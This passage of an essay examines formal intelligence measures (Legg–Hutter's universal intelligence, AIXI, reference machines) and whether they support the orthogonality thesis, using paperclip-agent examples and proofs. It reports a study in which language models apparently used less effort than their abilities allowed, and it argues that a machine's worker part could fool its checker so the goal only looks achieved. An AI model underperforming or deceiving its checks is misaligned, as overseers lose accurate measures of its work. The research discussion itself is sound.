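| Agent that always presses right | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward maximiser loses a little in the mirror workshop because it has to make one mistake before it knows which workshop it is in. The minimiser's score is the maximiser's with the sign reversed. The paperclip agent makes as many paperclips as possible and gets the same score as an agent that makes none.

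Alexander and Hutter prove that the same thing happens across all environments. Every environment has what they call a dual, which is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores reward acts the same way in both, so if it earns 0.3 in an environment by luck, it earns −0.3 in the dual. If every environment has the same weight as its dual, these rewards cancel and the agent's total score is zero.

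The result depends on four conditions. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and the negative of each possible reward must also be possible. Each environment must be computable, with an expected total reward between −1 and 1 for every agent. The reference machine must be symmetric, meaning that each environment is as complex as its dual. The agent's actions must not depend on the rewards it has received.

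The condition on the reference machine is the most demanding, since an arbitrary machine will not usually satisfy it. Alexander and Hutter build one that does by taking any universal machine and requiring each program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG. Programs that begin with POS run as before, and those that begin with NEG run with the signs of the rewards reversed. (They also need a technical condition on how the machine encodes histories.) Every program then has a mirror-image program of the same length. They argue that this removes a bias, because it is only a convention that positive numbers are rewards and negative numbers are punishments. Without this symmetry, the result can fail. For example, if by far the simplest environment on the chosen machine gives every agent a total reward of 1, every agent's score will be positive.

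Legg and Hutter's original measure has no punishments, so the zero result does not apply to it directly. Agents that ignore reward still collect some by luck. Leike and Hutter say a natural choice in their version is a symmetric weighting that gives the random agent a score of 1/2. The same cancellation would also put the paperclip agent at about 1/2. The AIQ test allows punishments, and the bit that reverses the rewards is equally likely to be on or off. To reduce noise, Legg and Veness ran each sampled program twice, once with the rewards reversed. If neither the program nor the agent involves chance, the paperclip agent's two results cancel exactly, so it would score no better than an agent acting at random.

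*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that makes it difficult to design a measure that gives zero to agents that ignore reward without also punishing the minimiser. In this paper, an agent is self-dual if swapping rewards and punishments would not change its behaviour. Every agent that ignores reward is self-dual. So is an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts as either the maximiser or the minimiser for the rest of the interaction. On any measure that averages performance over environments, this agent's score is halfway between the maximiser's and the minimiser's. If all self-dual agents score zero, the minimiser's score must therefore be the maximiser's with the sign reversed.

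### Vacuous or false

To apply the orthogonality thesis to Υ, we have to decide what counts as an agent's final goal, and neither way of deciding makes the thesis true.

One option is to read Legg and Hutter's framework literally and treat reward as every agent's final goal. The orthogonality thesis then means only that agents that want reward can differ in intelligence. Nobody denies that, and it gives no reason to worry about an AI that maximizes paperclips.

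Although Υ averages over many environments, it is also a score for success at a single goal, which is to collect reward in one environment that mixes them. Alexander and colleagues prove that any measure of this kind that meets some weak technical conditions is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in one particular environment. Leike and Hutter had already written Υ in this form, and the new result covers other weightings too.

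The formula for Υ adds up the rewards sent by the environment, so describing the paperclip agent as maximising a private reward, equal to the number of paperclips it makes, would not raise its score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes agents in roughly this way. Its universal agent maximises a utility function that can depend on the whole history, and different utility functions give different agents. Hutter's AIXI is the special case in which the utility is the reward that the environment sends.

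The other option is to allow agents to have final goals besides reward. Agents with different goals then can't all reach every level of intelligence. Only a policy that maximises expected reward can get the top score, and a policy that serves another goal will usually pass up some reward. On a symmetric machine, the paperclip agent scores zero as long as it ignores reward, however good it is at making paperclips. Its goal alone fixes its measured intelligence, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

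Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paperclip agent therefore does well on some machine, and so does an agent that does nothing. A high score obtained by choosing the machine this way would not be a sign of ability, so it would not help defend the thesis.

This counts against arguments for the orthogonality thesis that cite the Legg–Hutter definition as measuring intelligence separately from goals. Bostrom's argument is unaffected, since he did not define intelligence as Υ.

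### Collecting reward as a means

One could reply that a capable agent would collect reward whatever its final goal was. A person who cares only about stamps still goes to work, because stamps cost money. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that agents with many different final goals would seek money and other resources, so perhaps an intelligent paperclip agent would seek reward for the same reason and score highly on Υ.

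But reward in this framework is just a number that arrives with each observation, and unlike money, it can't necessarily be exchanged for anything. In some environments high rewards do lead to more paperclips, for example because a shipment of wire follows each one. An agent that wanted paperclips and noticed this would pursue high rewards. In the dual environment, the wire follows each heavy punishment instead, and the agent would pursue punishments just as eagerly. The two environments have the same weight on a symmetric machine.

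This argument shows that some agents that use rewards also score zero. Take an ideal paperclip planner, which is AIXI with the number of paperclips it sees in place of reward. It uses rewards as evidence about which environment it is in, and as a means to paperclips. Suppose its prior gives each environment the same probability as its dual. Then, after any history, it expects the same number of paperclips from each action as it would if every reward in that history had the opposite sign. Provided it breaks ties the same way, it makes the same choice in both cases, so it is self-dual and scores exactly zero on a symmetric machine.

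If the planner and the measure both give more weight to environments in which reward tends to come with useful things, the planner will seek reward more often than punishment and may score well. The real world may be more like this, since people who train machines often reward them with things that would help with many goals. But the planner's score then depends on how often paperclips and reward go together. When they conflict, it will choose paperclips, so it can match AIXI only if it never loses reward by doing so.

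Almost all the reward that counts towards Υ comes within a finite number of rounds, which is why a large enough look-up table can score almost as well as AIXI. A patient agent could therefore copy AIXI for a very long time, then make paperclips forever, and still score close to the top. If it cares only about the long-run average number of paperclips per round, the delay doesn't lower that average unless one of its early actions does permanent damage.

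That case shows that a nearly perfect score doesn't prove that an agent's final goal is reward. Some unusual goals other than reward are also compatible with scores near the top, so the thesis is not false for all of them. But these goals have to leave the agent free to collect reward during the rounds that matter to the score. Wanting a high long-run average of paperclips gives an agent no reason to collect reward early on, but no strong reason not to either. An agent that wants paperclips today would pursue them in those early rounds instead of reward.

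An agent might also collect reward because it expects a prize for doing well. If it thinks the examiners will give a paperclip factory to the highest-scoring machine, it has a good reason to do its best during the test. This could happen in a practical test like AIQ, where every episode ends and the agent may care about what happens afterwards. With Υ, there is no time after the test, because the measure adds up reward over all future rounds. If an environment did hand over a factory at some point, the agent's later behaviour would still count towards its score.

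### What the agent could do if it wanted

A more promising reply is that the paperclip agent *could* collect as much reward as AIXI if it wanted to. A chess grandmaster who has lost interest and plays carelessly is still good at chess in one sense, and perhaps a paperclip agent that scores zero is still intelligent in the same sense.

Alexander and Hutter suggest changing the measure to take the absolute value of an agent's score, so that −0.75 would count as 0.75. They say this would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They compare a low score to getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so getting them all wrong takes as much knowledge as getting them all right, and may be deliberate. They quote a similar remark by Plato's Socrates, that an ignorant person trying to lie would often tell the truth by accident, whereas a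 wise person could lie consistently.

With absolute values on a symmetric machine, AIXI and its twin would both get the top score. Alexander and Hutter regard the versions with and without absolute values as equally valid. The version without them measures performance, and the version with them measures an agent's ability to push reward consistently in either direction. They also point out that a reward minimiser would be as useful as a maximiser to anyone who knew what it was, because they could reverse its rewards. Finding out may be difficult, however, because on some symmetric machines no general procedure can determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative.

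But taking absolute values only helps agents that seek or avoid reward. The paperclip agent's score is zero, so it stays zero. Reversing the rewards wouldn't help either, because the agent would still make paperclips.

To find out what the paperclip agent could do if it wanted reward, one would have to make it want reward or offer it something it does want. Experimenters who work with animals face a similar problem. Legg and Hutter note that tests designed by people can be biased towards human senses, movements and motives, and that it is hard to separate an animal's ability to solve a task from its ability to work out what the task is. Motivation matters too. A rat that has just eaten may do badly in a maze with food at the end, so a sensible experimenter would test it again when it is hungry or try a different food. Υ does not adjust for motivation, because the agent gets the same kind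 of reward whether it wants it or not.

An agent's goal is easy to change if its design specifies the goal separately, as in the universal agent of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Replacing the ideal paperclip planner's count of paperclips with reward, and changing nothing else, produces AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. This is a reasonable way to assess the planner, but the score belongs to the modified agent. The original paperclip agent has a different policy, and its Υ score is still zero.

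Adjusting Υ can't remove this difference, because Υ depends only on an agent's policy. Suppose a finite look-up table copies the paperclip planner for the first billion rounds. During those rounds the two act identically, so no measure of their behaviour can distinguish them. But the planner would collect a great deal of reward if its goal were changed, whereas the table has no goal to change. Anyone who wants to say that the planner is more intelligent has to look inside them. Legg and Hutter chose not to look inside when they said that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a table.

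"Could if it wanted" therefore refers to a capacity that an agent would keep if its goal changed, while Υ measures how much reward the agent gets with the goal it has. Measuring the capacity also requires deciding which parts of the agent belong to its goal and which to its ability. This is easy for a planner with an interchangeable goal, but harder for an agent that knows a great deal about wire and nothing about chess because it has only ever cared about paperclips. If its goal were changed to winning at chess, it would play very badly at first, and its measured ability would depend on how long it had to learn. The decision could be harder still for the language models that Heylighen describes, which absorb knowledge and values together, because they may have no separate goal to replace.

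## When intelligence means success at the agent's own goal

The paperclip agent that scores zero on universal intelligence does much better under an own-goal definition, which gives it credit for making paperclips. Armstrong uses a definition of this kind. He takes "intelligent" to mean "efficient", and cares about whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. This makes the orthogonality thesis very easy to prove for idealised agents, which is a reason to check what the proof assumes.

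### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong starts by translating goals into utility functions, which works even for goals made of rules. For example, someone who wants only to do her duty maximises a function that gives 1 if she always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. He then points to AIXI, which he describes as more successful at reaching its goals than any other agent, up to a finite constant, and to computable programs of comparable efficiency. He writes that these methods "work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", so at this level of abstraction the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true".

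Such agents need impossible amounts of computing power. To get from them to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent some goal G and asking it to design a machine that would pursue G in the real world. The super-agent would design the most effective machine it could. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to name a goal for which this would fail, and say that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build an efficient machine with that goal either. He thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims.

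The thought experiment shows only that some machine is the best possible one for G, and that machine might still be very bad at achieving G. If G is to guess a stranger's randomly chosen password on the first try, even the machine the super-agent designs will nearly always fail. It counts as highly intelligent only if we compare it with other machines that have the same goal.

### A small proof

The idealised version of the thesis can be proved in a few steps. Suppose an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Its utility function gives each round a score between 0 and 1, based on the history so far. The rounds are weighted 1/2, 1/4, and so on, so the weighted total is also between 0 and 1. (Any other fixed discount factor would work too.) V(π) is the expected total for policy π.

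Some policy gets the highest possible V. There are only finitely many ways to respond to what might happen in the first n rounds, so one of them, πₙ, does best over those rounds. All the later rounds together are worth at most 2^(−n), so V(πₙ) is within 2^(−n) of the supremum of V over all policies. Because there are only finitely many ways to respond in the first round, infinitely many of the policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … respond the same way in it. Infinitely many of those also agree in the second round, and so on. The responses they agree on make up a policy, π*, that attains the supremum.

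For any m, π* matches some πₙ, with n at least m, over the first m rounds, so its total is at most 2 × 2^(−m) below the highest total. Since this holds for every m, π* earns the highest total. Choosing actions at random can't beat π*, because a randomised policy earns an average of what fixed policies earn. By the same argument applied to the opposite goal, a worst policy exists too.

Scores can then be put on a scale from 0 to 1:

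S(π) = (V(π) − V(worst)) / (V(best) − V(worst))

This requires the best and worst policies to have different values. If a goal concerns only tomorrow's weather, which the agent can't affect, every policy has the same value, so there is no scale.

An agent can reach level c by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, then following the best policy with probability c and the worst policy otherwise. Its expected score is c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c. A policy as defined here can't store the result of the coin toss, but Alexander and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to. They construct a policy that calculates from its past actions how likely it is to be following each of the original policies, and weights its next action accordingly. In the paperclip workshop, where the best policy always presses left and the worst always presses right, an agent at level 0.7 would press left first with probability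 0.7. If it did, it would press left forever, because only the best policy starts that way. Every history has the same probability as it would with the coin toss, so the construction works for utility functions as well as rewards.

So for every goal that an agent's choices can affect, and every level from 0 to 1, there is an agent with that level of intelligence at that goal. The proof also covers agents that don't know which environment they are in, since we can treat their uncertainty as a single mixed environment, as with AIXI.

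### When there is no best policy

AIXI maximises only reward, so extending it to other utility functions takes further mathematics. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's discounted sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. A utility function is continuous if any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Discounted sums are continuous because rewards in distant rounds add little to the total.

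They also give an example with no optimal policy. An agent has a button that gives a reward only the first time it is pressed, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens in round t. Pressing in round 2 gives 0.5, and pressing in round 10 gives 0.9. Waiting one more round always gives a larger reward, but never pressing gives nothing. This utility function isn't continuous, because an agent that waits a million rounds before pressing has the same history until then as one that never presses, yet it gets almost 1 instead of 0. The thesis still holds for every level of success below 1, since an agent can choose at random between pressing late and never pressing, but no agent reaches 1.

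Some discontinuous goals don't have this problem. The long-run average number of paperclips per round is discontinuous, because two histories can be identical for a billion rounds and still have different long-run averages. But always pressing left is still the best policy for this goal in the workshop.

Wyeth and Hutter raise another difficulty. Some of the programs AIXI considers as possible environments eventually stop producing observations. One interpretation is that the agent has died. In one of their environments, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each round and a risky action gives 2, but each risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards stop at that point and the rounds are weighted 1/2, 1/4 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

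The other interpretation is that the program has merely stopped predicting, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. One cautious rule is to assume the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the risky action can never do worse than the safe one, and always choosing the risky action has a value of 4/3. The two interpretations lead to opposite actions. A utility function that covers only endless histories therefore doesn't fully specify a goal, and anyone who uses one must also decide how to value interrupted histories.

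### What a score of 0.5 means

The proof gives every goal a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't connect the scales. Suppose one agent wants a light to be on and can press one of two buttons, "on" or "off", once. Another wants to open a safe with a six-digit code and gets one try. The first agent can score 0.5 by pressing a button at random, but the second must have worked out a great deal about the code to score 0.5. Under the own-goal definition, the two agents are then equally intelligent, even though there is no ability they have in equal measure. Expected utility theory can't connect the scales, because an agent's utilities still represent the same preferences if all of them are doubled or increased by 10.

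The proof also gives no reason to think that an agent with a low score has the goal at all. The worst policy for making paperclips is the best policy for preventing them, so an agent that scores 0.1 at the first goal scores 0.9 at the second. Such an agent is more naturally called a competent saboteur than an incompetent paperclip maker. The reward-minimising twin of AIXI is an extreme case. Using a random policy instead of the worst policy as the zero point would help identify saboteurs, but a machine that sorts mail all day would still have a score for paperclips without pursuing that goal.

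High scores have the same problem. For any policy that doesn't use chance, we can define a utility function that gives a point for each round in which the agent does what the policy says. The policy is then optimal for that utility function. Armstrong himself writes that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions "can always be seen as maximising a certain utility function". By an own-goal definition, a machine that presses the same button forever is perfectly intelligent if that is its goal. Such a definition is therefore useless without an independent way to decide what an agent's goal is.

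### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure that reflects how hard a result was to get. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it got. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach that fraction. If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, an agent that gets its favourite has 10 bits, and one that gets its fourth favourite has 8. Turning on the light takes 1 bit, and opening the safe takes about 20.

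Measuring optimisation power in bits lets us compare the two agents, but the thesis no longer holds for every goal. An agent that wants only the light on can never show more than 1 bit, however brilliant it is, so that goal can't be combined with an intelligence level of 20 bits.

The number of bits also depends on how we weight the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares an agent's results with a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. If a timer would have opened the safe anyway, an agent that opens it gets no credit.

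One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also helps people get unlikely things they want. Another pointed out that finding the highest of many peaks seems harder than climbing a single hill, even if both end at an equally improbable point. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes account of the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can handle, as well as its optimisation power in bits.

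He also suggests saying that something has a goal only if this makes the overall description of events shorter. Suppose a coin lands in some jumbled sequence of heads and tails over 30 tosses. Claiming that a powerful mind wanted exactly that sequence would credit the mind with 30 bits of optimisation, but specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the claim explains nothing. Even when a goal does shorten the description, there may be a better description that doesn't mention goals. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we can say that without giving the coin a goal.

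Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, turned a similar idea into a measure of policies. Roughly, for a given goal and set of beliefs, it takes the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the one being measured, where simple policies that need little compute are more likely to be drawn. It converts that probability into bits, with more bits for a lower probability, then subtracts the bits needed to specify the goal and the beliefs. The policy's intelligence is the highest score it gets under any goal and beliefs. The goal of doing exactly what a particular program does takes about as many bits to specify as the program itself, so it doesn't raise the program's score. The goal of winning at chess takes few bits to specify, but no simple policy that needs little compute plays well, so a strong chess program gets a high score.

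The orthogonality thesis is not trivial to prove on this measure. On the scale from 0 to 1, a coin toss is enough to reach any level, but for this measure Kosoy listed as an open problem finding an increasing series of levels with a policy between each one and the next. Some goals are also incompatible with high levels. These include easy goals, because a random policy has a good chance of doing as well as the best one, and goals that take as long to describe as the behaviour that achieves them. Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity is similar but less strict, since it rules out only goals that would cripple an agent.

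### Planners that accept any goal

We need to know what the agent that wants the light on would do with other goals before we can say that it could be brilliant. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and returns a policy for pursuing it. An agent is then a planner plus a goal.

Write p(g) for the policy that planner p returns when we give it goal g, and S(p, g) for that policy's score on g's own scale. We can define the planner's intelligence as a weighted average over goals:

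I(p) = Σ w(g) S(p, g)

where the weights w(g) add up to 1. Universal intelligence is also an average of this kind, but there the agent has to discover from its rewards what each environment wants. A planner is told.

Under this definition the thesis takes one line to prove. A planner with any level of intelligence can be given any goal, and changing the goal can't change its intelligence, because I(p) already averages over all the goals it might receive. This follows from defining a planner as something that accepts every goal, so the proof doesn't show whether minds are like that.

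Armstrong sees the same limitation in arguments about machines with a replaceable utility function. He points out that many possible designs, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans, aren't built this way. We would first have to find the planner in them.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to infer its goal. They consider machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so such a machine has to infer both a person's goal and the planner that turns the goal into behaviour, including the mistakes.

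Their first theorem is that any goal is compatible with any policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the goal it receives and always returns the policy in question. More observation wouldn't solve the problem, because they assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

For the agent that always presses left in the workshop, three of the possible explanations are especially simple. It may have no preferences and press left out of habit. It may want to press left and always do what it most wants. Or it may hate pressing left and always do what it most hates. Each explanation pairs a planner with a goal, and all three predict the same behaviour. The second planner looks excellent and the third looks terrible, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the agent's goal or its intelligence.

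Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't help, because the bizarre explanations are no more complicated than the sensible ones. Running a correct planner on its goal reproduces the policy, so no correct pair of planner and goal can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation is just the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the goal, so it is about as simple as any explanation could be. An explanation that people would find sensible, such as that someone wants to be healthy but gives in to cake, contains more information because it separates what the person wants from what she gets wrong. The reverse explanation, which pairs the opposite goal with a planner that does the opposite of what its goal recommends, is about as simple as the sensible one.

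The argument depends on how we measure simplicity. One could design a programming language to make the sensible explanation the shortest, and the authors say that what counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

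This also limits Yudkowsky's test. Describing something as pursuing a goal may shorten its description, but so may describing it as hating the goal and always failing to avoid it. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent policies have nearly unique goals on her measure, which would partly answer Armstrong and Mindermann. She later said she thought her formal version was false, though another version might work.

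We can still observe a planner directly if we can give a machine a thousand different goals and watch what it does with each. We have to assume, though, that the machine pursues each goal we give it.

### Average and spread

A claim stated using the planner definition could still be false. Suppose there are only two goals, making paperclips and winning at chess, with equal weights.

| Planner | Score when given paperclips | Score when given chess | Average |
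|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lopsided | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both planners have an intelligence of 0.6, and we can give either of them either goal, so the thesis as stated holds for both. But only the even planner is equally good at both goals. An agent made from the lopsided planner and the goal of winning at chess has average intelligence but loses nearly all its games.

If every possible planner were good at the same goals and bad at the same others, the one-line proof would still hold. But the conclusion that matters for AI risk, that a machine could be extremely capable while pursuing a goal that people would hate, might be false for the goals we worry about. A thesis worth arguing over must cover the spread of a planner's scores as well as their average. One version is that for any level, there is a planner that reaches it on every goal. This version needs the missing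 common scale, because 0.6 at paperclips and 0.6 at chess may be very different achievements. It is also too strong, since some goals are harder than others.

The strong form of the thesis in Yudkowsky's reference entry avoids both problems. On this version, goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals", meaning that wanting an outcome adds no difficulty beyond the problem of how to bring it about. If aliens offered us a fortune to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, we couldn't do it. Nor could we make a scrambled numerical summary of the quantum state of the universe come out as 0 as often as possible. An agent that wanted either of these things for its own sake would also fail, but that would be no evidence against the thesis.

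The strong form of the thesis compares an agent that wants something with one that is paid to get it. Both are scored on the same goal, so we don't need to compare success at making paperclips with success at chess. If the lopsided planner scores 0.2 at chess and would do no better for a large fee, its low score reflects the difficulty of chess or its general lack of skill. If it would score 0.9 for the fee, then it plays worse when winning is its own goal, which is evidence against the strong form.

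In judging how difficult a goal is, Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding actions that bring about the outcome. If an agent also found it unusually hard to make sure it kept wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them, that would count against the thesis. He excludes from the thesis goals that also specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing them.

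Armstrong argues that if an agent can work toward a goal, a similar agent could have that goal as its own. He points out that someone with a gun to their head will pursue almost any goal with great care, and that the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. He suggests building the threatened worker and the gunman into one machine. The gunman part need not be clever, because it only has to check whether the goal is being met and punish the worker part if it isn't. The whole machine then pursues the goal about as well as the worker would.

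The argument works best for goals that are easy to check. If the gunman part can be fooled, a clever worker part has a reason to fool it, and the machine will then make the goal look achieved instead of achieving it. Checking also uses resources, so the combined machine may do slightly worse than the worker alone. For goals such as making paperclips, the argument makes it unlikely that a machine that wants the goal would do much worse than one that only works toward it, but it doesn't rule out a small difference.

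### Measuring effort in language models

The planner definition assumes that a machine does its best at whatever goal we give it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested something close to this assumption. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it with a ratio:

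GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

The formula resembles the own-goal scale in the proof, but the bottom is a random policy's performance instead of the worst policy's, and the top is what that particular agent could do if it used all its relevant abilities. A weak model that fully uses its relevant abilities therefore scores 1, and a strong model that uses them only partly scores less.

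The tests used a simulated world of 3, 4 or 5 blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the simplest main task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia would appear. The last task combined all of these, so the model had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

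To estimate full capability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it believed were tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated builder averages 17 cm, and the model averages 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice and the simulated builder gains 2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

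They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, by too little to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and built its towers without doing so. The towers were not the best possible.

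There were other gaps between ability and effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on goal-directedness across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated full capability.

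Confusion from long conversations doesn't fully explain why the models did worse in the larger tasks. When the team took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The results depend on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. A model that was more motivated on the full task than on the separate tests would look more goal-directed than it was. The results also depend on the model understanding how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though for three of the four tasks the instructions had to include a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. The experiment excluded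 "thinking" models because they often invented the environment's replies. It covered only one simple environment, and newer models may behave differently.

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), warns that an agent may consistently fail because it lacks ability, even if it has the goal. The study tests the agent's behaviour and also searches its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, for goal-related information. Examining activations might help with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though someone still has to decide which internal patterns count as a goal.

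Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish tasks quickly, and either aim could conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score might therefore come from a model that is effectively pursuing a different goal, which is the same difficulty that low scorers pose in the proof.

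The models in this experiment built towers because somebody had asked them to, so they were more like the worker whom the aliens pay than the agent that wants paperclips. Testing the strong form of the thesis would require two copies of the same model, one trained to value tall towers for their own sake and the other only instructed to build them. If the first copy built consistently worse towers after equal training and practice, that would be evidence of the extra difficulty that Yudkowsky says doesn't exist.

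## Why the score depends on the reference machine

The even planner and the lopsided planner tie at 0.6 only because paperclips and chess have equal weights. If paperclips had a weight of 0.9 and chess 0.1, the lopsided planner would average 0.92, while the even planner would still average 0.6. With the weights reversed, the lopsided planner would average 0.28. Anyone who calls one planner more intelligent than the other has to say how much each goal counts.

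Legg and Hutter saw the same problem in IQ tests. One test may stress logical puzzles and another language, and the total score depends on weights that reflect the examiners' culture and values. They hoped to avoid this by basing their weights on computation, which doesn't belong to any culture or species.

Universal intelligence (Υ) assigns weights to environments, but each environment includes its own reward rule, so weighting environments also weights goals. The paperclip workshop and the clean-floor workshop, for example, each have their own complexity, which depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for counting paperclips, programs for paperclip environments are shorter, so those environments get more weight. In a more realistic example from Legg and Veness, a reference machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments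 that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program.

Some critics reject simplicity as a basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says it "cannot sympathize" with Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. But even someone who accepts the appeal has to choose a reference machine to measure simplicity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Υ as its formal definition of machine intelligence and calls its incomputability the "big crux". Even if Υ could be computed, someone would have to choose a machine first.

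### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A universal machine can imitate any other machine. If U and V are both universal, some program makes V behave like U, much as an emulator lets a modern computer run games written for an old console. V can run any of U's programs with this emulator placed in front. An object's complexity on V is therefore at most its complexity on U plus the length of the emulator, and the same holds with U and V swapped. This is the invariance theorem. The emulator's length doesn't depend on the object, so the difference between the machines is relatively small for very complex objects.

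*Realism about the external world* (2026) says that theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because their theorems hold whichever machine they choose. These theorems often include an unspecified constant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) keeps such constants small by assuming that everyone can agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too.

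The ranking of two agents can depend on the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so changing the complexity by a constant multiplies or divides the weight by a constant factor. Suppose there are only two environments, a paperclip workshop and a game of chess. One agent is perfect in the workshop and useless at chess, and the other is perfect at chess and useless in the workshop.

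| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the workshop | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Complexity of chess | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Paperclip specialist's score | 0.25 | 0.03125 |
| Chess specialist's score | 0.03125 | 0.25 |

The machines satisfy the invariance theorem with a constant of only 3 bits in each direction. Each agent behaves the same way in both columns, but the paperclip specialist scores eight times as much as the chess specialist on machine A and an eighth as much on machine B.

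A large enough lead would keep the ranking the same on both machines. With a constant of 3 bits each way, switching machines can multiply or divide any weight, and therefore any agent's score, by at most 8. In the worst case the leader's score falls by a factor of 8 and the other agent's rises by the same factor, so the theorem guarantees the ranking only if the scores differ by more than a factor of 64. Scores can't exceed 1, so two agents that both score above 1/64 are never far enough apart. Real emulators are also much longer than 3 bits. With 100 bits each way, the scores would have to differ by more than a factor of 2^200, which is over 10^60.

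If the measure allows punishments, even this guarantee no longer holds. An agent's score then includes both positive and negative terms, and a different reference machine can enlarge the negative terms and shrink the positive ones enough to make a positive score negative.

### Letting one environment decide

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is constrained. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* restates his main result, which is that for any environment and any margin of error, however small, there is a reference machine on which an agent's result in that one environment determines its measured intelligence to within the margin.

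Such a machine is easy to build. Its one-bit program "1" simulates the paperclip workshop, and every other program consists of twenty-one 0s followed by an ordinary program. The workshop then has a weight of 1/2, and everything else shares a total weight of less than one in two million. The machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with the 0s in front, but an agent's score is half its value in the workshop plus a negligible amount.

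Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single environment of this kind can be a good measure of intelligence. His proof covers agents and environments that don't involve chance. An agent that replays another agent's recorded actions in the same environment, ignoring everything it sees, gets exactly the same reward. On the rigged machine, a recording of the best possible paperclip maker would therefore score almost as well as any agent could.

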